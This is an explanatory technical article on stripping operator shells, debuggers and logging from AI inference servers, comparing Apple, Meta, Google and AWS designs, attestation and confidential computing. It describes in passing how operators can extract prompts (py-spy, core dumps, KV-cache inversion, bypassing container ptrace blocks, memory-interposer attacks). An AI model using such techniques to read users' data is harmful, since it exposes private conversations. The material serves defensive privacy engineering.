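# Removing privileged operator access from AI inference servers

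## What operators can do on an ordinary inference server

An inference server is a computer, usually in a data centre, that runs a trained AI model to answer users' requests. When someone types a question (the prompt) into a chatbot, it goes to such a server, which sends back the answer. Operators are the many people who look after these servers, including administrators, data-centre staff, contractors and the site reliability engineers who keep the service running. A node is one production server, or one virtual machine on it, that processes users' requests.

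On an ordinary service, an operator with enough privileges can log in to a node and do almost anything there, including reading what users have typed. Since 2024 a few companies have built services that remove this ability: Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, Google's Private AI Compute, and Amazon's Mantle, which underlies its Bedrock service. Engineers on these systems use a small set of approved metrics and diagnostic commands instead of logging in.

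### Why the prompt is readable on the server

A language model does arithmetic on the prompt. The server splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), replaces each token with a number, and passes the numbers through the layers of the model, which then produces the answer one token at a time. The server needs the readable prompt because the model would produce nonsense from text scrambled by ordinary encryption. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the June 2024 post that announced its service, accepts that the hardware "requires unencrypted access to the user's request", and that this rules out the kind of end-to-end encryption that protects iMessage, where the server only has to pass the message along. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) judges it far too slow for a busy language-model service.

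Encrypting the connection protects data from eavesdroppers on the network, but not from whoever runs the server. The usual protocol, TLS, only protects data between the user's device and a machine that belongs to the provider and holds the key. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, takes the location of its TLS key file as a launch option. Larger services often decrypt earlier, at a load balancer, the machine that spreads incoming requests across the nodes.

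The prompt also sits in memory in a less obvious form, the key-value cache (KV cache), which the server keeps to avoid repeating work. For every token so far, the cache holds two lists of numbers that the model uses to pick the next token. A person can't read these numbers, but Luo and colleagues turned them back into text. In their most general attack, the attacker runs a separate copy of the model, computes the cache entry that each candidate for the first token would produce, and keeps the candidate whose entry is closest to the captured one. The attacker then repeats this for each later token in the prompt. Trying the most likely tokens first shortens the search. The attack needs the cache and the model's weights, and a provider has both. Services almost always leave the cache unencrypted because encrypting gigabytes of it would slow every reply.

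The values a model computes in its middle layers can also reveal a user's prompt. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, describes a near-complete recovery of a 4,112-token medical-consulting prompt from a middle layer of the open-weight model Llama-3, with a token-matching score of 86.88.

### An ordinary incident

Suppose that response times on a chatbot double at three in the afternoon. The dashboards show which nodes are slow and don't show why.

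The engineer on call logs in to an inference server over SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote machine. SSH gives the engineer a shell, a program that runs typed commands, which they use to list the running processes, check memory use and look through recent logs. With an administrator's account ("root"), the engineer can also access every file on the server, including old logs, files left by earlier crashes, the TLS key and the model itself. The engineer may not have seen any prompts yet, but only their own restraint prevents it.

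When a server process is busy and the logs don't explain why, the standard advice is to attach a debugger, a tool that can pause a running program and inspect its memory. In the forum thread *vLLM 0.20.1, Radeon AI 9700, 1 CPU core at 100%*, a user asked how to find out what a busy processor core was doing. The reply suggested the debugger gdb, the tracing tool strace, the profiler py-spy and debug-level logs, and asked the user to send the results to the vLLM developers. py-spy can read a Python program's memory while the program serves live traffic, and with one extra option it prints the local variables of the functions then running. In a function that handles a request, those variables very likely include the prompt. NVIDIA's *CUDA-GDB*, a debugger for the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the model's arithmetic, can write to memory as well as read it, so an operator could in principle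 alter an answer too.

Attaching to a running program usually requires root access, and Docker and Kubernetes, two common systems for packaging and running programs in containers, block this sort of memory reading by default. But the py-spy documentation describes ways around the block, which are granting the container an extra permission, running the tool from the host machine, or attaching a temporary debugging container. An operator can normally do any of these.

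So far the engineer can see only the requests in progress. The engineer next suspects that a particular kind of request, perhaps very long ones, is causing the trouble, and can check by turning on request logging. vLLM leaves it off by default, but an operator can restart the server with options that record requests and answers. Unless someone sets a limit, the log accepts prompts of any length. According to a reply in the forum thread *Vllm 0.16.0 version log changes*, newer versions print the prompt text only at the most detailed log level. The user who had asked was getting the model's answers in the log but no prompts.

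SGLang, another open-source serving program, also logs no request contents by default, but turning that logging on doesn't require a restart. Anyone with the admin key can raise the level of detail while the server runs, and one command makes it save every request to disk, with a hundred requests per file. This exposes much more than the debugger does, because it covers everyone who uses the node until somebody switches it off, and because companies tend to send their logs to a central store that many more people can search.

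Then the process hangs, and before restarting it the engineer saves a core dump, a copy of the program's memory. Operating systems can write one automatically when a program crashes, and the gcore command takes one from a running program. The file holds the prompts in progress, and often pieces of finished ones whose memory the program hasn't yet reused. It isn't hard to read. cyber.wtf's *Python Object Introspection* (2026) explains how to recover a program's Python objects from such a file, using the logic already in py-spy.

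GPUs can also produce core dumps, which by default save everything on the processor, including the KV cache. For a large model, that means hundreds of gigabytes. *CUDA Core Dump* (You, 2025), a guide from the vLLM project, recommends settings that leave the memory out, to reduce file size rather than to protect privacy. NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* confirms that engineers have to request these lighter dumps. *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code*, also by You, shows how to trigger a dump from a process that has frozen but not crashed. SGLang's *Observability* page describes a crash-dump option that, when enabled, makes the server save recent completed requests and unfinished ones after a crash so that an engineer can replay them.

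The engineer copies the dump to a laptop, finds the bug and restores normal service by five. Some users' conversations are now on that laptop and many more are in the log store, although nobody has broken a rule.

### Four risks, and the weights

Accidents like this one are probably the most common problem. Apple gives the example of an administrator who tries to back up data from a live server during an outage and copies sensitive user data along with it. Another example is a load balancer that logs thousands of requests wholesale during a troubleshooting session. After the incident, the copies remain wherever someone put them. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that Cybernews investigators found a storage bucket belonging to the AI service 302.ai that exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs containing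 personal information. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious party accessed them. The case illustrates the risk to stored copies in general, not to debugging files in particular.

An operator may also deliberately search for a particular person's conversations, such as those of a former partner or a politician. Public evidence from AI companies is thin, so the concern about insiders rests more on what operators could do than on known cases. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) describes staff raising concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* covers an accusation against one employee. Neither is evidence that anyone has read prompts off a live server.

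An operator reading conversations through a shell on the server is different from the company arranging for people to read them. OpenAI pays contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. Removing shell access from every node would not stop a company from collecting conversations and showing them to reviewers.

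A thief with a trustworthy engineer's credentials can do anything that engineer can. Apple points out that ransomware gangs routinely target administrators' accounts for this reason. An attacker who tricks the on-call engineer into giving up a login can open the same SSH session and start the same request dump, and the two sessions look alike on the node.

The last risk is an order from a court or government agency. Chatbot conversations can already come out in legal proceedings (Tech Times UK, *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets*, 2026). A company that deletes every conversation has no old ones to hand over, but if its staff can switch on logging, an authority may be able to order them to log a named user's future conversations, depending on the country's law. Staff who can't switch on logging can't comply, although the authority might then try to compel a change to the software.

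All of this access extends to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The weights are stored on the node as files, and while the server runs they are also in memory alongside the users' data. SGLang, for example, places the weights and the KV cache in the same fixed share of GPU memory. Stealing weights is easier to notice than stealing a prompt, because weights can run to hundreds of gigabytes and a prompt is usually a few kilobytes. But the risk of theft still gives a company a reason to keep operators off these machines, even if it has no interest in its users' privacy.

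### Apple's requirement

Apple addressed this in its June 2024 post with a design requirement called "no privileged runtime access". The node must contain no privileged interface that would let Apple's reliability staff bypass the privacy guarantees, even while they are handling an outage or another severe incident. Willison (2024), in *Private Cloud Compute*, describes the aim as preventing data from leaking even to Apple engineers with SSH access who are debugging an outage.

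The second half of the requirement is that nobody can expand privileged access while the node is running, for instance by loading additional software. Without that rule, the first half would do little to limit operators. If a node ships with a single, seemingly harmless diagnostic command, but that command can fetch and run another program, operators can use it to get a shell whenever they want.

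Most companies would want to keep an exception for emergencies, often called break-glass access after the fire alarm. Apple grants that the controls on such access may be well designed, but thinks it "exceptionally difficult to place enforceable limits on them while they're in active use". In the slow-afternoon example, approval and recording can control who opens a shell and keep a record of what they do there. But the command that copies a configuration file can also copy a core dump full of prompts, and the node cannot determine which of the two the incident requires.

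An emergency login might allow only a few fixed commands. But if nobody can add to those commands during an incident, the login is hardly break-glass access any more and is close to what Apple built.

When Apple extended the service to different hardware in Google's data centres in June 2026, its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* listed this requirement, unchanged, as a core one.

### How a user's device can check

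A provider can say that it has removed the shell, but users of an ordinary service can't verify this. Checking the claim starts with the trust boundary, which encloses the components that may handle unencrypted user data. On the ordinary service described above, the boundary would have to include the load balancer, the node, the log store and eventually a laptop. Apple's boundary includes only the nodes, and the load balancers outside it have no key that could decrypt a request.

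If a node is a virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares a physical one), whoever controls the physical machine, or host, can normally read the node's memory. A confidential virtual machine prevents this by having the processor encrypt its memory and isolate it from the host. It doesn't protect against someone who can log in to the virtual machine itself, so it complements removing the shell but can't replace it. Apple uses confidential virtual machines on Google Cloud but says it doesn't rely on them alone, even against attacks from the host.

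The check uses three more things. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of software or configuration. The node computes it as it loads the item, and any change to the item produces a different hash. An attestation is a statement of the node's measurements, signed by its hardware. A transparency log is a public record of the software releases that a node may run. The provider can add entries to the log but can't remove them unnoticed.

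The provider records each release in the transparency log and publishes the software so that outside researchers can check whether it contains a shell. Before sending a prompt, the user's device requests an attestation from the node, and it encrypts the prompt only to a node whose measurements match a logged release. A node with the shell put back therefore receives nothing it can decrypt.

This check also depends on the rule against enlarging access at runtime, because a measurement describes software only as it was when it loaded. If an operator could add an unmeasured tool an hour later, the attestation would still match the log even though the node had a shell again. Apple therefore uses its code-signing system to block any program Apple hasn't approved for that node, so that the attestation covers all the code the node can run.

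## Choosing whom to shut out, and from which layers

Before removing any access, the builder of a server should list every way a person could read users' data on a node or change the software that handles that data. Each entry should record who has the access, which account or key it requires, which part of the machine it opens, and what the person could do there. Someone judging a finished service can draw up the same list and ask the provider about each entry.

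The inventory has to cover more than logins. In the slow-afternoon example, the engineer got in over SSH, but without a shell on the node could still have deployed a new version of the software with request logging switched on, or asked a colleague who manages the virtual machines to save a copy of one. The inventory also has to include technicians who replace faulty memory and the staff of any cloud company that owns the machines. It has to include every automated account too, because whoever controls the deployment system can run their own software on every node without logging in.

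### Layers of access

A typical inference server has several layers. The application is the program that serves the model, such as vLLM. It often runs in a guest, a virtual machine with its own operating system. Underneath, the hypervisor creates the virtual machines and divides the processor and memory among them, and the host system is the operating system from which staff manage the physical machine. The management controller is a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own network connection. Staff can use it to restart or reinstall a machine that has stopped responding. The accelerator is the GPU or a similar chip.

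This is who can usually reach each layer of an ordinary server, one without a confidential virtual machine:

| Layer | Who can normally reach it | What they could read |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Engineers who write and deploy the serving software; anyone with its admin key | Prompts and answers, through logs, request dumps or a modified version |
| Guest system | Reliability engineers and administrators with SSH, console or cluster-administration rights | All the guest's memory and files, including prompts, the KV cache, weights and TLS keys |
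| Host system | The infrastructure team, or the cloud company's staff | The memory and virtual disks of every guest on the machine, and the network traffic in and out |
| Hypervisor | The same people, and anyone who can update it | The same memory; it can also pause a guest and save its whole memory to a file |
| Management controller | Data-centre operations staff, often over a separate network | The console screen and, after starting the machine from other software, any unencrypted disk |
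| Accelerator | Administrators of the system that controls it; people with hardware debugging tools | The KV cache, weights and intermediate values in its memory |
| Physical machine | Technicians, repair contractors and people in the supply chain | Any unencrypted disk they remove; with special equipment, data on its way to and from memory |

A person with access to a lower layer can usually read everything above it. If a company removes SSH from its guest virtual machines but leaves an ordinary host underneath, it keeps out the engineers who run the chatbot but not those who run the hosts.

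The company can fix this by removing logins from the host as well, or by using a confidential virtual machine, which encrypts its memory. A cautious builder would want both, because removing logins fails if the company misses a way to gain access, and memory encryption fails if the processor has a flaw that an administrator can exploit.

The number of layers a provider needs to close depends on whom it wants to shut out. A company that worries mainly about accidents by its own engineers might close the application and the guest, and leave the hosts to a small infrastructure team. A company that rents its machines and doesn't want to trust their owner also has to close the host, the hypervisor and the management controller. A company that promises the public that nobody can read their prompts has to close off every kind of access in the table, including that of its own technicians.

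### How far down each service goes

Apple's original nodes are physical servers built around its own chips. Apple left remote shells and interactive debuggers out of the whole machine, and a node can't enter Developer Mode, the setting that allows debugging on an iPhone. Because these restrictions cover the physical machine and not just a virtual machine on it, staff have no separately administered host from which they could read the memory.

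Meta removes operator access from fewer layers. Its white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026) covers the servers behind optional WhatsApp features such as message summaries and writing suggestions. The software runs in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors, with NVIDIA H100 GPUs attached. Meta has disabled SSH and console access to these virtual machines in production. On the hosts that run them, it monitors SSH logins and logouts, new processes, network connections, and changes to the kernel (the core of the operating system) and attached devices. Staff can evidently still log in to the hosts, and Meta depends on AMD's memory encryption to stop them from reading the virtual machines' memory.

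This arrangement lets staff repair and update a host in the usual way, and Meta says that watching the host lets it detect tampering without collecting more data from inside the guest, where users' messages are. But it relies heavily on the processor to protect the guest. AMD treats some attacks as outside what its technology covers, including side-channel attacks such as Prime and Probe. In that attack, a program fills a memory cache that it shares with its victim, then measures which of its entries the victim has displaced, which can reveal what the victim was computing. The attacker needs to run a program on the same processor, which a host administrator can do.

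The host also has to supply software packages when the guest starts, and one channel stays open afterwards for refreshed files and diagnostic commands. Meta's example of the risk is a host that swaps a file after the guest has checked it but before the guest uses it. Meta responds by accepting as few inputs as possible and checking them all, which is sensible but still leaves the host some access.

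Google uses a different method for each of its two kinds of hardware. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the servers that receive and route requests run in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors, much like Meta's. Gemini models run on Google's own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), using a hardened platform that Google built without a shell. The company rules out human access to user data even in "break glass" emergencies.

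Google describes the TPU platform's protection as "comparable" to that of standard confidential hardware. That may well be right, but Google is assessing a chip, a platform and a set of checks that it designed. On the AMD machines, a separate company makes the part that keeps the host out.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes the broadest claim. Its *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes a design that eliminates "any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data". Mantle runs models for Bedrock, the AWS service through which other companies use AI models. Operators can't log in to Mantle, and Amazon manages it through automation and secure APIs. For example, an operator might be able to request that a node be replaced, but couldn't open a shell on it to diagnose the fault.

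Mantle follows an earlier Amazon design, the Nitro System, which is the hardware and hypervisor under AWS's ordinary virtual machines. AWS staff have no login to Nitro hosts either, which protects customers who rent a virtual machine and run their own software in it. This isn't enough for Bedrock, because AWS runs the model-serving software there itself, and its engineers could in principle give themselves a login to the virtual machines running it. Mantle extends the no-login rule to that software.

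Customers can send Bedrock requests to two web addresses, only one of which has "mantle" in its name. Both now use the Mantle engine, according to AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, so customers get it whichever address they use.

A service can keep operators out and still retain customer data. Bedrock's Responses API stores conversations by default so that customers can continue them later. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* reports that Bedrock keeps data from one model, Claude Fable 5, for a mandatory 30 days. A customer should ask whether the no-access claim covers the storage for these records as well as the engine that produced them.

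### Apple's move to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to machines it doesn't own. For its most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and tool use by AI agents, it now uses NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. Google would normally administer everything there from the host downwards.

Apple runs its software in confidential virtual machines, with Intel's TDX protecting the guest's memory and NVIDIA's equivalent protecting the GPU. Google's Titan chip anchors the checks on the software that starts the machine. Designs that use confidential virtual machines usually treat the host as hostile, but Apple counts the firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware), the host system, the guest system and the application as trusted components, and applies its no-access rule to all of them.

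A component is "trusted" if it could expose users' data when subverted. Apple puts the host in that category, so outsiders must be able to inspect it and nobody, including Google, may have privileged access to it. The label therefore restricts Google, though it may sound like a concession. Meta leaves its host outside the category, so it can let administrators log in.

The difference would matter most if someone found a way around the memory encryption. An administrator with a host login on Meta's system could try to exploit the flaw immediately, while an administrator on Apple's would first need a way to run code on the host. Apple lists side-channel attacks among the threats it considers.

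Apple's approach takes more work, because a cloud company's ordinary host software contains administrative tools and isn't public. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple engineered an open-source host stack so that outsiders could inspect it. Inside the guest layer, a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input holds the keys a node uses to prove its identity. An attacker who exploits a bug in the program that reads incoming requests therefore doesn't immediately get the keys. Apple also keeps a ledger of the hardware and requires at least two vendors' chips to back the attestation of the most sensitive components.

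Apple said in June that the Google machines would ramp up towards the complete set of protections during a preview over the summer, but didn't say which protections would come later. Real use began in the meantime. NVIDIA said in June that its GPUs were "now used" in the service, and *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reported on 6 July that Apple was already using Google's servers for some new and upcoming features. According to InfoQ, Apple's own servers continue to run alongside Google's. The companies haven't disclosed which Google regions are involved or how much capacity Apple has reserved.

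Apple doesn't appear to have announced since then that the full protections are running. It promised to cover the Google machines in an update to its security guide later in 2026. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' published policies, has recorded two changes to the guide's front page. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the first, on 7 July, added 45 sentences and expanded the documentation rather than reflecting a change to the system. The list of topics ConductAtlas captured then has no entry for Google Cloud. The second came on 14 August, and ConductAtlas' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide* shows that version as still current on 21 October.

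Monitoring the guide's front page could have missed a change deeper in the guide. Still, anyone assessing the Google machines in late October seems to have had to rely on the June announcements, without the kind of detailed documentation that exists for Apple's own hardware.

### What an operator can still do

Operators of all these services can switch a node off. They can also give a guest too little processor time, hold back its network traffic or refuse to supply the files it needs to start. Meta describes denial of service as the main attack still open to a malicious hypervisor under AMD's technology. Such an attack wouldn't compromise users' privacy, provided that nothing readable survives a restart. Apple's nodes generate new random keys for their data volumes at every restart and don't keep the old ones, so anything previously written there becomes unreadable.

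An operator who had already compromised one node could take healthy nodes out of service to push more users' requests towards it. Apple limits the damage by having each device encrypt its request so that only a small set of nodes can decrypt it. The load balancer proposes the set without knowing who the user is, and outsiders can test its choices statistically for bias. When WhatsApp requests travel directly to a node, Meta uses random selection, requires a minimum number of nodes to select from and strictly limits retries. An operator could still catch some requests, but these measures make it hard to target a particular person's.

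Operators can also watch traffic from outside the node. They may see when a request arrived, how large it was and where it went, even if they can't decrypt it. Apple and Google hide the user's IP address by sending requests through relays run by other companies. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that the security firm NCC Group found a timing pattern in Google's relay that could identify users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because the pattern is hard to pick out when so many people use the system at once.

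Meta also uses a relay while the device is choosing a node. For some features, later traffic goes directly over Meta's own network, and then Meta may see the user's address. The size of encrypted traffic inside the system could also reveal how some of Meta's models classify what a user has written, if one classification produced a longer reply than another. Meta says it designed the system so that staff can't observe the size of that traffic.

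Some text leaves Meta's protected system on purpose. To get current information, the model can generate a web search query from the user's prompt and the conversation. The node sends the query unencrypted to Meta's ordinary infrastructure, which passes it to a search company. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity. It limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, and users can turn the feature off. But a 100-character query can still include an illness and a town, and an operator of the ordinary infrastructure might be able to read it.

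Bedrock customers aren't anonymous to AWS. They sign their requests with an AWS identity or a Bedrock key, and AWS attributes usage to them. An AWS operator may therefore be able to learn which company sent requests, when, and to which model, without seeing any prompts. This is usually acceptable to a business customer, but Bedrock protects less against targeting than the other three services do.

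Finally, some people need physical access to the servers. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with such access might extract data from a node that is in use. It takes high-resolution images of a server's components before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process. Google relies on data-centre security and encrypted memory. AWS customers similarly depend on Amazon's control of its buildings.

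Meta acknowledges that NVIDIA's confidential mode locks the GPU's debugging ports and performance counters but leaves two weak points. It doesn't encrypt the H100's memory or NVLink, the connection that carries data between GPUs when a model needs more than one. Meta considers interception difficult because the memory sits inside the chip package, the connections are very fast, and nobody currently sells equipment for tapping NVLink. The company is evaluating newer hardware, such as NVIDIA's Blackwell, that can encrypt the link.

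Encrypting main memory doesn't fully protect against physical attacks. Since 2025, academic researchers have published attacks that use inexpensive devices placed between a memory module and the processor. Some of these attacks work because the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, which lets an attacker recognise repeated values. In some cases the researchers recovered the keys that sign attestations. A stolen signing key is more serious than a stolen prompt, since an attacker could use it to make an unprotected machine pass as a genuine node. Intel and AMD have replied that attacks requiring physical access are outside the scope of these protections. That limit is reasonable for a chip maker, but it leaves the problem to the service provider, which has promised to shut out its own technicians. Apple and Meta both keep records of authorised machines, which make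 a stolen key harder to use on an unauthorised one.

A government could also try to use any remaining access. InfoQ quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asks what happens to Apple's guarantees if Google has to comply with a demand that Apple would have fought. Even if Google's staff have no command for retrieving prompts, they still have access to the buildings and the network, and it is unclear from Apple's public descriptions how a court would treat an order targeting either one.

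### What an outsider can check

The services differ most in how much of this a user has to take on trust.

| Service | What the user's device checks | What outsiders can inspect | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, own hardware | That the node's measurements match a release in the public log | Every production software image, and some source code | Apple's chips, and how Apple builds and certifies its servers |
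| Apple on Google Cloud | That Apple has cryptographically approved the software | The open-source host stack; Apple has also promised all binaries, research tools and access to live research nodes | The hardware vendors and, for now, which protections are already running |
| Meta | The guest's measurements, AMD's signature and a signed entry in a log kept by Cloudflare | The guest's programs, if Meta accepts the researcher as eligible | AMD, NVIDIA, Cloudflare, and Meta's handling of the hosts |
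| Google, as of November 2025 | The identity of the first server it contacts | Hashes of the server programs, and a summary of an outside audit | Google's internal checks on the servers behind the first one |
| AWS | Nothing about the node, if the customer uses standard software | AWS's published descriptions | The no-access claim as a whole |

Outsiders can check for a shell most directly on Apple's own hardware, because Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it. Apple's claims about the physical servers are harder to test from outside. For those claims, Apple (2026) has published a report, involving the auditor Ernst & Young, on its controls over the system that prepares nodes for service.

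At Meta, a researcher can check the guest in a similar way, though Meta keeps its models and system prompts private. Meta's transparency log is a simple list, so users depend on Cloudflare to keep it honestly. Many other logs instead use a Merkle tree, a structure that lets anyone confirm that an old entry is still there. Attestation also doesn't cover who has logged in to the host, so users can rely only on Meta's account of its monitoring for that.

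Google's November 2025 design left more of the checking to Google. A phone verified the first server, that server verified the next, and so on up to the TPUs. Each server compared the others with reference values that Google held internally. Google published a hash of each program before using it, but no one can tell from the hash alone whether the program contains a shell.

Google has since moved closer to Apple and Meta. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in September that the company had published a tamper-proof record of its server software and a new technical brief, and that devices would be able to verify the software before sending personal data. Google also announced plans to store users' context between sessions instead of erasing it, and to keep the decryption keys only on users' devices so that operators cannot read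 the stored context.

Bedrock customers have the least evidence that operators are shut out. AWS advertises that a company can move its existing OpenAI software to Bedrock by changing only the web address and the key, but software moved this way doesn't check a node's attestation. AWS says it has removed every login from Mantle, and it may well have, but customers would have no way to notice if it put one back.

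## Removing shells, debuggers and unapproved code

Turning off SSH on a server achieves very little if operators can still run new software there, because that software can include a shell. An operator who can start containers can start one with an SSH server inside it, and one who can copy a file to the node and run it can copy a shell, which is an ordinary program of about a megabyte. A plug-in for the serving software can open a connection to an engineer's laptop and run whatever commands come back. Even a model file can provide a shell if it uses Python's pickle format, because a pickle can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads it.

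A builder therefore has to take three steps: leave the tools out of the node's software, prevent the node from running any code outside the approved release, and make both facts visible in the attestation. (Who may approve a release is a separate problem.)

Apple says its code-signing system would stop a shell from loading further programs, but it left the shell out anyway because such open-ended access would be too useful to an attacker. Even without other programs, a shell's built-in commands can read a file, which may contain something a user typed.

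### Apple's fixed list of programs

Apple's nodes run a cut-down version of the software underneath iOS and macOS. Apple removed the shell, the debugger and the usual data-centre tools for inspecting a running system. The nodes can't enter Developer Mode. They also lack the programs that a debugging session needs, so a flaw that switched the mode on would still not give an attacker a working debugger.

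To keep new code out, Apple uses a trust cache, which is a list of the programs that may run. Apple's *Trust caches* explains that on a Mac, the list holds a hash for each compiled program. Whenever a program starts or loads more executable code, the system hashes the new code's signing record and looks for that hash in the list. On a Private Cloud Compute node, Apple signs the list and approves it for that particular node. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on the chip, loads the list, after which nobody can add to it while the node is running. An engineer who managed to copy a profiler such as py-spy onto the node couldn't start it.

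A Mac's owner can turn this enforcement off by lowering the machine's boot security setting. A server operator must not have that option, so the attestation has to cover how the node started as well as the programs on it.

Programs can also run code that was never stored in a file. A just-in-time (JIT) compiler writes machine code into memory and runs it, which is how web browsers speed up JavaScript. An attacker who can get a program to do this can run anything, and there is no file for the system to check. Apple's nodes block the kind of memory region that a JIT compiler needs. This restriction makes the system harder to build, because a lot of open-source AI software compiles code for the GPU when it starts or when it receives a new kind of request. Apple avoided the problem by writing its own serving software. Anyone who uses existing software has to compile everything in advance and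 include the results in the release.

If the kernel alone enforced these checks, an attacker who took it over could switch them off. On M2 and later chips, Apple has moved them to separate components. The Trusted Execution Monitor (TXM) decides which code may run. The Secure Page Table Monitor, which has more privilege than the kernel, protects the tables that control how programs may use memory. According to *Tracing Back to the Source*, a research blog post on these components, TXM also handles Developer Mode. An attacker who can write to the kernel's memory should therefore still be unable to run new code or turn on debugging.

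The trust cache covers compiled programs but not scripts, which an interpreter such as Python reads as data. If Apple added a Python interpreter to the cache, operators with a way to send it scripts could do nearly everything they could do with a shell. So a builder needs to leave out interpreters as carefully as shells, or at least make sure that nothing from outside can reach them.

Permitted programs can also have bugs. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records one in Apple's node software, a mistake in handling file paths that could have leaked sensitive information to an attacker with a privileged network position. Apple has fixed it. Apple wrote the parts that control inference in Swift, a language that prevents many of the memory errors attackers use to take over programs. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the company also offers up to $100,000 to anyone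 who can run unattested code from a privileged network position.

Even with a fixed list of programs, a node's behaviour can change. The contents page of Apple's security guide, as captured by ConductAtlas, lists settings that can change while a node is running. An assessment of the system should cover what each of these settings can do.

### Meta's minimal Linux guest

Most builders can't design their own chips and operating system, so Meta's approach is easier to copy. Meta starts with CentOS 10, a standard version of Linux, and removes every service the guest doesn't need. This leaves the kernel, an agent that produces attestations, some metrics collection and a bridge to the host. The kernel loads no extra modules except the GPU drivers. This matters because a kernel module can read the memory of any program on the machine.

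Meta also removed the guest's network interfaces. All traffic passes through a few controlled paths over VSOCK, which connects a virtual machine to its host without using network addresses. If someone got an SSH server into the guest, it would have no network interface to listen on, and its traffic would still have to go through one of those paths. The same restriction makes it harder for an attacker who exploits a bug to send data out.

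Meta has one channel that stays open while the guest runs, through which the host supplies fresh copies of things like the list of withdrawn releases. A second channel, for files that never need updating, closes before the guest receives any user's request.

The model-serving software arrives separately, in a container. While the guest is starting, a loader measures the container, compares it with the transparency log's signed entry, and starts it. The loader does this only once, so Meta has to reset the virtual machine to run a different version. In practice, Meta starts new virtual machines with the new version, sends new traffic to them and shuts down the old ones. Most companies swap the container on a running machine, which is faster, but that would leave the node with an attestation for software it no longer runs.

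Meta prevents model files from bringing in unapproved code by using safetensors, a format that can hold weights but not executable code. Its transparency log also has an entry for what Meta calls an "LLM runtime kernel cache", presumably the GPU code that the serving software would otherwise compile itself.

Meta's design looks weaker than Apple's in one respect. Apple checks each program every time it starts, whereas Meta checks its software as it loads and then relies on new code having no way in. Meta serves its models with vLLM, which is largely written in Python, so the container almost certainly includes a Python interpreter. An attacker who found a serious flaw in vLLM would have more tools available there than on one of Apple's nodes. Meta has removed dependencies that vLLM doesn't need, and the container limits what a compromised program can reach, but neither measure stops an interpreter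 from running a script.

A builder using Linux can tighten this further by configuring it to refuse to run programs from any writable directory, which stops the simplest way to add a new program. Linux also has two settings that even root can't reverse until the machine restarts, which makes them much more useful here than an ordinary permission. One blocks new kernel modules, and the other, the strictest level of a feature called Yama, blocks debuggers from attaching to any process.

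### Debug settings in the hardware

Removing shells, debuggers and unapproved code from the guest is futile if the host can read the guest's memory through a debugging feature in the processor. Chip makers include such features so that developers can find bugs in confidential virtual machines.

On AMD's SEV-SNP, which Meta uses, the host supplies a policy when it creates each guest. Bit 19 of the policy controls whether debugging is allowed. If it is on, the host can have the processor decrypt any page of the guest's memory or write to it. The equivalent on Intel's TDX, which protects Apple's guests on Google Cloud, is bit 0 of the guest's attributes. With that bit on, the host can read the guest's private memory and the state of its virtual processors. Nobody can change either bit after the guest has started.

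Turning on debugging doesn't change the guest's measurement, because the software is the same. The debug bit is in a separate field of the signed attestation, so a client that only compares hashes with the transparency log would send its prompt to a node even if debugging lets the host read its memory.

NVIDIA's GPUs have a similar setting with three modes: CC-Off, which is normal operation; CC-On, which activates all the confidential-computing protections; and CC-DevTools, which lets developers look for bottlenecks in their programs. According to an NVIDIA slide deck, *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, CC-DevTools turns the protections off, although the driver sends data along the same paths as in CC-On. Nobody can change a GPU's mode while it is running, so an operator can't switch a busy production GPU to CC-DevTools.

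With the H100's confidential mode set to CC-On, the driver blocks all work until someone marks the GPU as ready, normally after checking its attestation (NVIDIA, 2024). In developer mode the GPU becomes ready automatically, so a server that skips the attestation check would start work as usual on an unprotected GPU. NVIDIA's release notes list this as a known issue and tell users to check the attestation first. This check will fail for a GPU in developer mode.

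According to the same notes, NVIDIA's profiling tools and GPU crash dumps worked with that release, but the debugger cuda-gdb did not. Crash dumps can expose the KV cache, and a builder can't assume that confidential mode prevents this exposure.

Two other features can expose a GPU to its host. JTAG is a standard test port that engineers use to pause a chip and inspect its internal state. Performance counters record events such as memory accesses. They contain no user data, but an attacker may be able to work out what the chip is processing from the pattern of counts. CC-On disables the counters, and Meta lists JTAG among the interfaces that the H100 locks in this mode. The GPU's firmware could in principle undo the lock, but the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that once the firmware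 has loaded, it can't change until the next reset.

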